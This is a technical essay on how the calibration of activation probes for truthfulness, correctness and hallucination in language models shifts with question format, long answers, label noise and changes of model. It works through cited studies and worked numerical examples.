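A researcher can test the same fact with a true/false statement, a multiple-choice question or an open-ended question. Changing the format alters several things for a probe at once, so scores calibrated in one format may not be calibrated in another. The table uses the fact that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut as an example.

| | True/false | Four options | Open |
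|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "Hartford is the capital of Connecticut." | "What is the capital of Connecticut?" with Bridgeport, Hartford, New Haven and Stamford as options | "What is the capital of Connecticut?" |
| Token the probe reads | The full stop, or the model's verdict | The end of each option, or the model's answer letter | The end of the question, the end of the answer, or "Hartford" within it |
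| Candidates in the prompt | One | Four | None |
| Source of wrong answers | The dataset's builder | An examiner writes them and the model picks one | The model |
| Chance that a blind guess is right | 50% | 25% | Almost 0 |
| Base rate for a truth probe | Whatever the builder chose, often 50% | 25% | Depends on the model's answers |
| Base rate for a correctness probe | Rarely far below 50% | Rarely far below 25% | Anything from 0 up |

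Wrong answers written by a question writer include some that the model would never produce. The model's own wrong answers are ones to which it assigned a fairly high probability, so their activations probably look more like those of right answers. A truth probe trained on the question writer's wrong answers may therefore score the model's own mistakes too high.

### Lucky guesses

Suppose a model knows 40 percent of a set of facts and guesses evenly on the rest. It will be right 40 percent of the time on open-ended questions, 55 percent with four options and 70 percent on true/false statements. Prior correction doesn't suit this change because it assumes label shift, in which the activations behind right answers keep the same distribution. With four options, 27 percent of the right answers are lucky guesses, and their activations resemble those behind wrong answers.

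If s is a calibrated score on the open questions, where being right requires knowing the answer, then the chance of being right with m options is

s + (1 − s)/m

| Score on open questions | True chance, four options | Prior correction gives | True chance, true/false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

Prior correction is least accurate at low predicted probabilities, because it doesn't account for the quarter of four-option questions that a model would get right by guessing at random. Platt scaling has a similar problem, since its curve approaches 0. Models don't guess evenly among the options, because they can eliminate an implausible one or favor a plausible wrong one, so their accuracy when guessing may be above or below 25 percent.

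Guessing also lowers the AUROC, because a probe that detects whether the model knows the answer can't separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones. A probe that detected this knowledge perfectly in all three formats would have an AUROC of 1 on the open questions, but 0.86 with four options and 0.79 on true/false statements.

### Four scores that add up to 1.6

A correctness probe gives one score for the option the model picked. A truth probe can score all the options, and then a researcher has to decide whether to leave those scores independent or make them add up to 1. Here are some invented scores for the Connecticut question:

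| Option | Independent score | Divided by the sum | Normalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridgeport | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Hartford | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| New Haven | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Stamford | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Sum | 1.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each independent score is plausible by itself, but exactly one of these cities is the capital, so a calibrated probe's scores must sum to 1 on average over many such questions. A sum of 1.60 on a single question doesn't prove miscalibration, because other questions may have sums below 1. A probe trained on statements of which half are true will tend to give sums above 1, and prior correction to a base rate of 25 percent would reduce the sum here to 0.83.

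The last column uses the fact that exactly one option is right. If the scores were independent probabilities, the chance that only option i is true would be proportional to its odds, o = p/(1 − p), so the normalized probability is

o_i / (o_1 + o_2 + o_3 + o_4)

The normalized probabilities are the softmax of the four logits. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves them unchanged, so normalization removes any error in b, including one that affects only questions on a certain subject. It doesn't correct an error in the length of the weight vector. Doubling that length would raise Hartford's normalized probability from 0.62 to 0.86. Unlike temperature scaling, normalization can change the AUROC over a pool of questions, because it can reorder options from different questions.

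Normalization does harm when the list may not contain a right answer. If four candidates score 0.10, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.02, the probe has rated them all as unlikely to be right, but normalization raises the best one to 0.49. That's reasonable for an exam question with one guaranteed answer. Independent scores are safer for candidates that the model wrote, since all or several of them may be right.

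### Where the answer is

With multiple choice, the answer is often a single letter at a predictable place. An open answer may continue for several sentences after the important word. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, compared correctness probes at different tokens of free answers. These are the AUROCs for Mistral-7B-Instruct, with a separate probe for each dataset and token:

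| Token | Trivia | Pronoun reference | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| End of the answer | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Last token of the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

So a probe that always reads the last token may do well on answer letters and worse on free text only because it is reading the wrong token. These results are about ranking and don't establish how a change of token affects calibration, but there is little reason to expect one constant b to suit both an answer letter and a full stop three sentences later.

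Orgad and colleagues used another language model to find the exact answer when simple matching failed, and they dropped questions for which it couldn't extract a valid answer. This avoids giving the probe an unfair clue, but it can also change the base rate.

It is also hard to ensure that a probe reads activations from before the model answers. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, initially cut a model's reasoning at the line marked as its final answer. A later audit of 1,557 answers to logic questions found that 56 percent had already stated the correct conclusion above that line, so a probe reading up to the cut could be checking a stated answer instead of predicting one.

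### What counts as correct

Multiple-choice answers are easy to grade, but open-ended answers require researchers to choose a grading rule, and the meaning of a probe's score depends partly on that rule. Orgad and colleagues generally accepted an answer if the right label appeared before any wrong alternative, and excluded refusals. If a model gets 500 questions right, gets 300 wrong and refuses 200, its base rate of correct answers is 62.5 percent if refusals are excluded and 50 percent if they count as failures.

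Automatic grading by word overlap can be very inaccurate. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, had a person check 100 answers from each of three datasets. On science questions, grades from ROUGE-L, a common overlap measure, matched the person's 55 percent of the time, while grades from a language model judge matched 94 percent of the time. On trivia questions, the figures were 85 and 98 percent.

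Suppose a grader rejects 30 percent of right answers, perhaps because of their wording, and accepts 5 percent of wrong ones. Answers with a 90 percent chance of being right will pass only 63.5 percent of the time. Evaluated on the grader's labels, a probe calibrated to human judgement would look badly overconfident. Training a probe on those labels would make it look calibrated, but its scores would be much too low.

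Grading can also mark too many answers correct. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, models wrote out conclusions to logic problems, and replacing keyword grading with language model judges cut the share of answers graded correct from 15.7 to 5.5 percent. By the judges' standard, scores calibrated to the keyword labels would be nearly three times too high on average. The regrading also widened the gap in ranking performance between a probe and ten visible features, such as length and format. With keyword labels, the features did about as well as the probe under transfer (AUROCs of 0.870 and 0.856). With the judges' strict labels on a 4-billion-parameter model, the features reached 0.947 and the probe 0.818.

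A limit on answer length can change the labels. Kirin found that 60.6 percent of a model's answers to school mathematics problems counted as correct with a limit of 224 tokens, and many of the others counted as wrong only because they were unfinished. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2 percent of the answers that the grading program could read were correct.

Open-ended questions also require deciding when two answers mean the same thing. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) groups repeated sampled answers by meaning and treats each group's frequency as the model's confidence. This measures calibration for sampled answers rather than for probes. A long answer with several claims can also be partly right, so one label for the whole answer is not enough.

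### What activations add to simpler signals

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) compared open recall with multiple choice in cybersecurity. Models either gave the catalogue number of an attack technique or software weakness from its name and description, or picked a letter in a multiple-choice question. The probes read activations from a layer 70 percent of the way through the model, averaged over the catalogue number's tokens for open recall and taken at the answer letter for multiple choice.

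Li and colleagues first built a strong predictor that used no activations. Its inputs were the answer, the answer's length, format and text, the prompt, and generation signals such as token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers. They then measured how much adding the probe raised the AUROC.

| Model and format | Without activations | Probe alone | Combined | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
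| Qwen2.5-7B, open | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, open | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

The probe was better on the open questions but added less beyond the simpler signals there. This may not hold for open questions in general, because the grading rule made this task unusually easy for the simpler signals.

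An answer counted as wrong only if it contained a catalogue number that doesn't exist, so a real number for the wrong weakness counted as correct. The same numbers could appear in both the training and test data. With Qwen, knowing which number the model had written was enough for an AUROC of 0.983, so the probe could improve on this very little.

The multiple-choice gain also depends on which simpler signals are included in the comparison. Qwen usually replied with just a letter, while Llama's typical reply was almost 900 characters long. When Li and colleagues added the full reply to the simpler signals, Llama's gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039.

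They trained a separate probe for each format and measured only ranking, so the study doesn't show how a probe trained on one format would perform on the other. Qwen's answers passed 92 percent of the time on open recall and 82 percent on multiple choice. Prior correction for that difference would lower a score of 0.90 from a recall probe to 0.78 on multiple choice, but the result would mean little, because "correct" means "not invented" in open recall and "the right option" in multiple choice.

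### Difficulty before the answer

A probe applied before the model answers can do well just by recognizing hard questions. Kirin tested this on a looped model, which runs the same layers several times for each token. The questions asked whether a statement was true, false or unknown given some facts and rules. The probe read the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and the test used only answers that had not stated a conclusion by that point.

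On an initial set of 599 questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for the model's token probabilities. Kirin then generated 1,164 harder questions and gave the comparison predictor six facts about each one, including the length of the proof. The probe reached 0.683 and the comparison predictor 0.681. Together they reached 0.734, but the 95 percent interval for the probe's contribution ran from −0.006 to 0.109. (One of the six facts was which option is correct, which nobody would have for a new question.)

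Difficulty can't explain all of the probe's success, because Kirin also compared right and wrong answers to the same question, and the probe scored the right one higher in 74 percent of 73 pairs. However, a simple classifier based on the words of the same 48 tokens reached 75 percent. The probe's success also came mostly from pairs in which the wrong answer came sooner, so it may have been detecting how soon the answer came. On school mathematics, the probe picked the right answer in 53 percent of pairs, which is consistent with chance.

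*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* reports that, before the model answered, four measures of difficulty ranked better under transfer than every activation probe.

None of this measures calibration, but a probe that relies on question difficulty can become miscalibrated when the question format changes. Suppose a probe trained on three-option questions gives easy ones 0.90 and hard ones 0.50, and both scores are calibrated. If the model picks an option at random whenever it can't recall the answer, it recalls the answers to 85 percent of the easy questions and 25 percent of the hard ones. If the same questions were open-ended, the probe would still give the hard ones 0.50, but the model would get only 25 percent of them right. The probe would still rank the easy questions above the hard ones.

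### Moving a probe between formats

The 2024 blog post *How well do truth probes generalise?* was an early large test, covering roughly 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13b-chat from eight training methods, 18 datasets and ten layers. Among probes from layer 13 onwards, 36 percent recovered more than 80 percent of the accuracy of the best probe trained on the test dataset. The best probe overall recovered 92.8 percent on average.

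Those figures make transfer look better than it is, because guessing also scores well on this measure. If the best probe for a two-way dataset is right 60 percent of the time, guessing, which is right 50 percent of the time, recovers 83 percent of its accuracy. The datasets came from three earlier papers with different prompt formats, and the transfer results clustered by paper. One format ended every prompt with a phrase about the answer's plausibility, and the post suggests this may have moved the probe away from the token where truth becomes clear.

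Most of the tests compared answers to the same question, which cancels any constant added to the logits, just as normalization does. Where that was impossible, the post used the cut-off that worked best on the test data. The post therefore gives no evidence that a cut-off carries over to new data, let alone that a probability does.

Orgad and colleagues were more pessimistic after testing how well correctness probes transferred among ten datasets, including trivia, mathematics, film reviews and pronoun questions. Most AUROCs were above 0.5, but the probes rarely beat a simple measure based on the model's output logits for the exact answer. Transfer worked better between tasks that need similar skills, such as two kinds of factual recall.

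Their measure was also generous, because they counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7 on the grounds that a reversed signal is still informative. That is reasonable for studying what the activations contain, but someone using the probe without new labels wouldn't know to reverse it and would tend to trust wrong answers more than correct ones.

Srey and colleagues came closest to testing format itself. They grouped seven datasets into short answers, yes/no questions and multiple choice, and measured both AUROC and ECE. These are AUROCs for Qwen3-8B on datasets that the probes hadn't trained on:

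| Input to the probe | Same format | Different format |
|---|---|---|
| Last-token activations | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Share of attention on the prompt | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Spread across layers, plus output entropy | 0.76 | 0.75 |

The ordinary activation probe worked well on a new dataset in the same format but lost most of its ranking ability when the format changed. The probe in the last row uses only three numbers per answer, two for how much the activations differ between layers and one for how uncertain the model's next-token predictions are. Such a small input gives the probe less room to learn the peculiarities of answer letters. But it doesn't guarantee that a probe will transfer, since probes using just one of the layer measures sometimes ranked the same test answers in nearly opposite orders, depending on their training data.

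Calibration was poor even without a change of format. Averaged over models and datasets, the ECE was 0.216 for last-token activations and 0.154 for the three-number input. With about 200 test answers per dataset, a perfectly calibrated probe with evenly spread scores would still have an ECE of about 0.07. Srey and colleagues used AUROC to decide when to stop training, so some overconfidence is unsurprising. Under transfer, they found that the inputs that gave the best ranking were not necessarily the best calibrated, and that some of the smaller inputs stayed comparatively well calibrated.

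*Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) uses probes to adjust a model's activations, then measures the ECE of the model's own multiple-choice answers rather than that of the probes. The method improved calibration less clearly on a dataset with much longer options, which suggests that format can matter even within multiple choice.

Srey and colleagues' datasets differ in subject and difficulty as well as format, so their ECEs can't separate the effects of the base rate, the token probed and the meaning of "correct". Question length may not matter much, since AUROC stayed the same when Mishra and colleagues expanded short medical questions into case descriptions. A cleaner test would use the same facts in all three formats and grade every answer by its content, including the text behind each letter. The researcher could then compare probes at the answer token with probes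 at the last token, and resample the answers to equalize the base rates. Any remaining calibration error would have to come from the activations or from lucky guesses. Comparing the observed frequencies at low scores with the guessing rate would help distinguish the two.

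## From short answers to claims in long texts

An answer to a trivia question makes one claim, so one score is enough. A biography written by a model contains dozens of names, dates and places, some right and some invented. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-12B write roughly 77,000 detailed answers. The answers averaged 65 checkable details each, about 15 of which had no support on the web. Stacey and colleagues' probes, which gave each long answer a single score, ranked long answers poorly under distribution shift.

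As in shorter open-ended answers, the last token can come well after the claim of interest, and averaging the activations over the whole text dilutes the signal from each claim. A five-token date in a 500-token answer, for example, makes up 1 percent of the tokens averaged. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes this dilution in step-by-step reasoning, where each new step changes the pooled activations less as the text grows.

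The claims also depend on each other. A wrong birth year can lead to a wrong age at graduation, and *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes how errors compound across reasoning steps. So even if the score for each claim is calibrated, multiplying the scores may not give the probability that the whole answer is correct. Suppose answers have 20 claims each, and 95 percent of all claims are right. If errors are independent, about 36 percent of answers contain no error. If instead a quarter of the answers have a fifth of their claims wrong and the rest have none wrong, 95 percent of claims are still right, but 75 percent of answers contain no error.

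Dependence also makes a test set less informative than it looks. A hundred answers with 65 details each give 6,500 scores, but if errors in the same answer have a correlation of only 0.1, those scores carry about as much information as 880 independent ones. Researchers should therefore compute confidence intervals by resampling whole answers, as they would whole questions.

### A score for every token

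Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, score each token as the model writes it. Their probes predict errors, so a high score here means that something is probably wrong, the reverse of the probes in earlier sections. The method has five steps:

1. A model answers thousands of factual prompts that ask for as many specific details as possible.
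2. Claude Sonnet 4, with web search, marks the entities in each answer (people, dates, quantities, citations and so on) and labels each one "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". The last two both count as hallucinated.
3. Each token takes the label of its entity. Tokens outside any entity count as negatives.
4. A linear probe reads the activations about 95 percent of the way through the model's layers and gives every token a score.
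5. The highest token score within an entity becomes the entity's score.

A second version also trains low-rank adapters, small additions to the model's weights. This improves detection but can change what the model writes, so training needs a penalty to limit the change.

Giving all the tokens of an entity the same label causes a problem. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final digits are wrong, and there is little reason for the activations at "born" to look suspicious. The loss therefore has two parts:

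loss = (1 − ω) × Σ w_i × L(y_i, p_i) + ω × Σ L(y_s, max p_i)

L is log loss. The first sum covers all tokens and compares each score p_i with the token's label y_i. The weight w_i is 10 for tokens inside an entity and 1 for the others, which are far more numerous. The second sum covers entities and compares the highest score in each with the entity's label y_s, so one high-scoring token is enough to flag an entity as hallucinated. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, which shifts the emphasis from tokens to entities.

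Another option is to score whole claims. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (Gupta and Buscaldi, 2026) describes the probes of Han and colleagues (2025) as giving each claim a single factuality score. This avoids combining token scores, but someone has to divide the text into claims first, and a claim usually isn't complete until the sentence ends. Entities have clearer boundaries, but many errors connect real entities in a false way, such as a real scientist elected to a real academy in the wrong year. Obeso and colleagues found that their annotator handled such cases by marking a longer phrase. The median entity in one model's answers had 5 tokens, and a tenth of entities had 13 or more.

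### How well the scores rank, and how they transfer

These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. Semantic entropy, the comparison method, samples ten continuations, groups them by meaning and measures how much they disagree.

| Test data | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
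| Trivia, short answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The training data contained no medical dialogues or mathematics problems, so the ranking carried over to at least some new kinds of material. It is still far from reliable. On the long factual answers, with the threshold set to wrongly flag 10 percent of the entities that were not hallucinated, the linear probe caught 65 percent of the hallucinated ones and the probe with adapters caught 72 percent.

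Obeso and colleagues trained linear probes for Llama-3.1-8B on either long answers or short trivia answers alone. On trivia, the probes trained on long answers had an AUROC less than 0.05 below that of the probes trained on trivia. On long answers, the probes trained on trivia were about 0.10 below those trained on long answers, and the gap persisted as the number of trivia training examples grew. Labelling trivia answers is cheap, but it doesn't replace labelling long ones. Because AUROC only measures how well a probe ranks answers, these results don't show whether its probabilities stay calibrated.

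The trivia set would distort a probe's calibration even on trivia. The researchers sampled five answers to each question and kept only questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times. If the model answers a question correctly with probability q, the odds of five right answers against five wrong ones are (q/(1 − q))⁵, so this filter multiplies the logit by five. A question with a 60 percent chance of a right answer is usually discarded, but when it is kept, it is labeled right 88 percent of the time. A probe that could recover q perfectly from the activations would therefore learn logits five times too large for unfiltered questions. The filter probably also raises the AUROC by removing most borderline questions, so the trivia row isn't directly comparable with the others.

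### Why token scores need recalibrating

The maximum of several noisy scores is biased upwards. Suppose an entity has a 20 percent chance of being hallucinated, and each token's logit equals the correct value plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the score at the average maximum logit, first with independent noise and then with noise correlated at 0.75 between tokens.

| Tokens | Score, independent noise | Score, correlated noise |
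|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 13 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| 200 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The second column of scores is more realistic because neighbouring tokens share most of their context. Those scores still depend on length, even when the probability doesn't.

Obeso and colleagues' loss partly prevents this. Once ω reaches 1, the probe is trained on the maximum itself, and the best constant b makes the average entity score equal to the share of entities labelled hallucinated. But b is fitted to the mix of lengths in the training data. For mathematics, where there are no marked entities, they take the maximum over the whole solution, which can be hundreds of tokens long. Harder problems tend to need longer solutions, so some of the probe's ranking performance on mathematics could come from length alone. Its scores would probably be too high on long, correct solutions.

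A correction fitted on entity scores could include the logarithm of the number of tokens in the entity as a second input. Fitting separate corrections for short and long entities would also work, given enough labels. Either way, the researcher has to fit the correction after taking the maximum, because taking the maximum of calibrated token scores reintroduces the bias.

Weighting entity tokens tenfold also changes the scale of the scores. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, of which 300 belong to entities, and 60 of those 300 belong to hallucinated entities. The base rate of hallucinated tokens is 6 percent. With the weights, they count as 600 out of 3,700, or 16 percent, and the token part of the loss pushes the weighted average score towards 16 percent.

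Prior correction can't fully undo this, because the weight depends on whether a token is in an entity and not on its class. If the probe can identify a token as part of an entity, the hallucinated share is 60 out of 300 with or without weights, so the score should stay at 0.20. But suppose the probe can't distinguish between 100 tokens, of which 10 are hallucinated, 10 belong to sound entities and 80 are ordinary text. The right score is 0.10, but the weighted one is 100/280, or 0.36. No single constant corrects both groups. As ω rises, the token term fades and the weights matter less, but then nothing in the loss keeps the scores of ordinary text low.

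Token base rates can also be very low. Gupta and Buscaldi train classifiers on activations to find the first token of each hallucinated passage. Only 2.4 percent of tokens in their test data for SmolLM2 were such starting points. A small neural network reached an AUROC of 0.90, but only 32 percent of the tokens it marked were real starting points, and it found 39 percent of the real ones. In the test data for Mistral-7B, which came from another dataset, 0.48 percent of tokens were starting points. Under pure label shift, a calibrated probability of 0.50 on the first dataset would become 0.16 on the second.

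### Errors in the labels

As with automatic grading, mistakes in an annotator's labels carry over to the probe's scores. To find out how accurate their annotator was, Obeso and colleagues rephrased passages from Wikipedia, planted 904 factual errors in them and ran the annotation again. Claude caught 80.6 percent of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8 percent of the sound entities. If 20 percent of entities are really wrong, the labels will therefore show

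0.20 × 0.806 + 0.80 × 0.158 = 0.29

Only 56 percent of the entities labelled hallucinated would then be real errors. A probe calibrated to the truth would have an average score of 0.20 against a labelled hallucination rate of 0.29, so its measured ECE would be at least 0.09.

That calculation treats every missed error as an entity labelled sound. But the annotator never marked the missed errors, and it correctly labelled every planted error it did mark. Missed errors are therefore absent from an entity-level test set, while in training they count as ordinary text, with the low weight. The next table compares the two assumptions for groups of entities with different true error rates.

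| True error rate | Labelled rate, missed errors count as sound | Labelled rate, missed errors drop out |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 5% | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 20% | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| 90% | 0.74 | 0.90 |

Both versions agree at the low end, where most entities are. A probe calibrated to the labels would never score a fact much below 0.16, even one that is certainly right. To anyone who wants to leave low-scoring claims unchecked, those claims would appear several times riskier than they are. Platt scaling fitted on the same labels can't remove this floor.

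If the annotator's error rates were known and the same for all entities, a user could work backwards from the table to correct for them. But the rates probably differ, because obscure names are harder to verify. Models also tend to get those names wrong, so false flags may be concentrated among entities that already score high. Obeso and colleagues expect natural errors to be harder to check than planted ones. They had a person check 50 labels, and that person agreed with Claude on 84 percent of them, but the sample is so small that the 95 percent interval is roughly 74 to 94 percent. A few hundred careful human labels, used only for the final correction, would improve calibration more than thousands of extra automatic ones.

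The base rate also depends on what counts as an error. Prasad and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro check about five million entities twice each, and moved any entity with conflicting verdicts to "insufficient information". The final labels were 65.5 percent "supported", 22.9 percent "not supported" and 11.6 percent "insufficient information". Their probe predicts only "not supported". Obeso and colleagues' rule would also count "insufficient information" as an error, which would raise the base rate in the same texts from 22.9 to 34.5 percent.

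### Text that has to match a source

Some probes check long text against a document in the prompt. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, studied news summaries, dialogue replies based on a given fact, and restaurant descriptions written from a list of attributes. Annotators marked the smallest pieces of text that must change for the response to agree with its source, and a token counted as hallucinated if at least two of three annotators marked it.

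These labels record whether the article supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. If a summary adds a correct fact that the article neither states nor implies, the added words count as hallucinated. A score from a probe trained on these labels could be perfectly calibrated to them and still be wrong as a probability that the claim is false.

The annotators agreed only moderately about which responses contained a hallucination. Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.39 to 0.55. The share of responses with at least one hallucination ranged from 28 percent for summaries to 70 percent for dialogue. The probes did well on the task they were trained on but transferred poorly to other tasks. They also transferred poorly from errors that people had planted to errors that the model made itself. CH-Wang and colleagues measured classification,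 not calibration, but the poor transfer from planted errors is a reason to be cautious about using such errors as a source of calibration labels. Scores fitted to obvious edits may be far too low on a model's own mistakes, which are more plausible.

Neighbouring tokens in such text nearly always share a label. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that in RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on supplied documents, 90.2 percent of tokens that follow a hallucinated token are also hallucinated, compared with 0.6 percent of those that follow a non-hallucinated token. The collection has 2.3 million tokens but only 13,277 hallucinated passages, and the passage count better indicates how much evidence it contains about errors.

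*CORTEX* (2026) uses this pattern by smoothing the token scores, so that neighbouring tokens tend to get the same label. Smoothing can remove isolated false alarms, but it also changes the scale of the scores. Suppose five neighbouring tokens each score 0.8 because of the same piece of evidence, and the base rate is 50 percent. If the smoothing treated them as five independent pieces of evidence, it would multiply their 4 to 1 odds together and return 0.999. The smoothed scores therefore need their own calibration check, even if the raw scores have passed one.

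### Calibration of scores for single claims

Few studies of long text plot scores against observed frequencies. *HalluScan* (2026) does so for hallucination detectors that aren't probes. One detector had the second-highest AUROC of the six (0.638) but an ECE of 0.372. Where its scores were between 0.05 and 0.20, hallucination rates were 39 to 69 percent. The detector with the lowest ECE, 0.083 after a correction, ranked fourth in AUROC.

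For activation probes, the best evidence comes from Prasad and colleagues. They use one probe to locate entities and a second to give each one a single score based on all its activations, so there is no need to take a maximum. On held-out answers from the same kinds of prompt, the second probe had an AUROC of 0.94, and its scores closely matched the observed frequencies. Scores for single claims in long text can therefore be calibrated when there is no distribution shift, at least against the labelling model's verdicts.

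They then used the probes on new answers from a version of the model trained to correct its own mistakes. Of the entities that scored at least 0.7, 88 percent were actual errors. This is consistent with calibrated scores, but the test is weak because calibration only requires a figure between 70 and 100 percent.

When the model inserted corrections into its answer as it wrote, it made fewer errors afterwards. Unsupported entities fell from about 15.8 to 9.6 per answer, and from 25 to 16 percent of all entities. If only this error rate had changed (pure label shift), a calibrated error probability of 0.70 would drop to 0.58, and the share of entities above the cut-off that were real errors would fall from 88 to about 82 percent. That share fell only to 85 percent because the probe also flagged a smaller fraction of supported entities. A monitor that intervenes should therefore be calibrated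 on text written with the interventions switched on.

Obeso and colleagues' probes look much worse on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. In one experiment, the model stopped and declined to answer as soon as any token scored above 0.5, so every answer it completed had a maximum score of 0.5 or less. If these maximum scores were calibrated probabilities of error, at most half of the completed answers would be wrong.

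| Model | Wrong answers, no monitoring | Wrong answers among those that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 72% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 51% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 81% | 62% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 91% | 77% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 94% | 89% |

The two Llama models are at the limit, and the other three are well past it. Obeso and colleagues present the experiment as a way to make answers more reliable. It did that, but the share of questions the 70B model attempted fell from 76 to 19 percent. As a calibration test, the experiment shows that the scores are far too low. The base rate could explain much of this. The standard training data for the last three models contained only long answers, where most entities are probably not hallucinated. If 30 percent of the training entities were labelled hallucinated, correcting the prior to match Qwen's error rate would raise a score of 0.20 to 0.91.

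## New models and changed versions of a model

Obeso and colleagues trained separate probes for each of their five models, because a weight vector fitted to one model is meaningless on an unrelated one. Often the two models have different numbers of activations per token, such as 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B and 5,120 in Qwen2.5-14B, so a probe for one has the wrong number of weights for the other. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both have 4,096, but entry 17 in one doesn't correspond to entry 17 in the other, because each model's training started from its own random numbers. Someone could shuffle a model's activations and rearrange its weights to match without changing the text it produces, but an old probe would then multiply each activation by a weight meant for another.

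A user who switches models can train a new probe on the new model, or have another model read the new model's text and apply the probe to the reading model's activations. If the new model is a changed version of the old one, the user can also keep using the old probe.

### A second model as the reader

A probe on a reader model keeps working whoever wrote the text, but the text must also be run through the reader. Obeso and colleagues tested their probes with adapters on text from each of the other four models. The AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of that of a probe tested on its own model's text. Probes on larger readers had higher AUROCs, though larger readers also had larger adapters. Text from larger writers was harder to judge, perhaps because a small reader never learned some of the facts that a large writer gets right.

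A reader model relies less on its own knowledge when it is given the source documents. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) used answers from RAGTruth, which six models wrote from supplied documents. The reader processes the documents, the question and the answer in one pass and generates no text. The probe averages the reader's activations over the answer's tokens at a layer near the middle, reduces them to 512 dimensions and applies logistic regression. It predicts whether the answer contains anything the documents don't support, so a high score again counts against the answer.

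They trained on 15,090 answers and tested on 2,700. Across four reader models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.879 to 0.894 and the ECE was 0.073 to 0.088. Asking the same models directly whether the answer contained unsupported material gave AUROCs of 0.418 to 0.728, although this used a single untuned prompt.

A perfectly calibrated probe would have an ECE of about 0.02 on this many answers, so the scores are somewhat miscalibrated. Class weighting is a likely cause, because it fits the scores to a base rate of 50 percent, while only 34.9 percent of the test answers were hallucinated. Under pure label shift, a score of 0.5 should be corrected to 0.35.

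The base rate also depends heavily on which model wrote the answers. GPT-4 hallucinated in 9.3 percent of its test answers and Mistral-7B in 55.8 percent. If the two models differed only in this rate, a score of 0.8 from the balanced probe would mean a 29 percent chance of hallucination for GPT-4 and 83 percent for Mistral. Rathmayr and colleagues report that the ECE reached 0.121 on one type of task. For individual models, they report F1, which fell from 0.76 overall to 0.40 on the two models with hallucination rates near 10 percent. F1 measures neither ranking nor calibration, and the base rate alone explains much of this drop. For example, a probe that detects 76 percent of hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 14 percent of sound ones has an F1 of 0.75 at the overall rate and 0.50 at 10 percent.

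All six writers appear in the training data, so the researchers also refitted the probe with one writer left out at a time. They reported that this lowered AUROC by at most about 0.02, which suggests that the probe can rank a new writer's answers almost as well. The result doesn't help set the constant for a new writer, because that writer's error rate is unknown until someone grades its answers.

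Averaging the probe's score with the score of a detector that marks unsupported passages lowered the ECE to 0.037, from 0.073 for the probe alone and 0.101 for the detector alone. The improvement is plausible if the two err in different directions, but they may not do so for another writer.

### A stronger writer

Suppose a reader's probe predicts whether an answer is right, so that a high score is good again. It gives every answer either 0.8 or 0.3, and it is calibrated on a writer that gets 60 percent of questions right. A new writer gets 85 percent right. Under pure label shift, 1,000 answers from each would look like this:

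| | Old writer | New writer |
|---|---|---|
| Answers scoring 0.8 | 600, of which 480 right (80%) | 725, of which 680 right (94%) |
| Answers scoring 0.3 | 400, of which 120 right (30%) | 275, of which 170 right (62%) |
| Average score | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.19 |

The probe ranks answers as well as before, but every score is too low. Discarding answers that score below 0.5 used to remove 120 right answers and 280 wrong ones. With answers from the new model, it removes 170 right answers and 105 wrong ones.

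Adding 1.33 to every logit would fix these scores. Real scores may need more than that if the reader doesn't recognize some of the stronger writer's correct facts and scores them as if they were made up. The remaining errors may also be subtler, which would make the ranking less accurate.

### Which labels carry over

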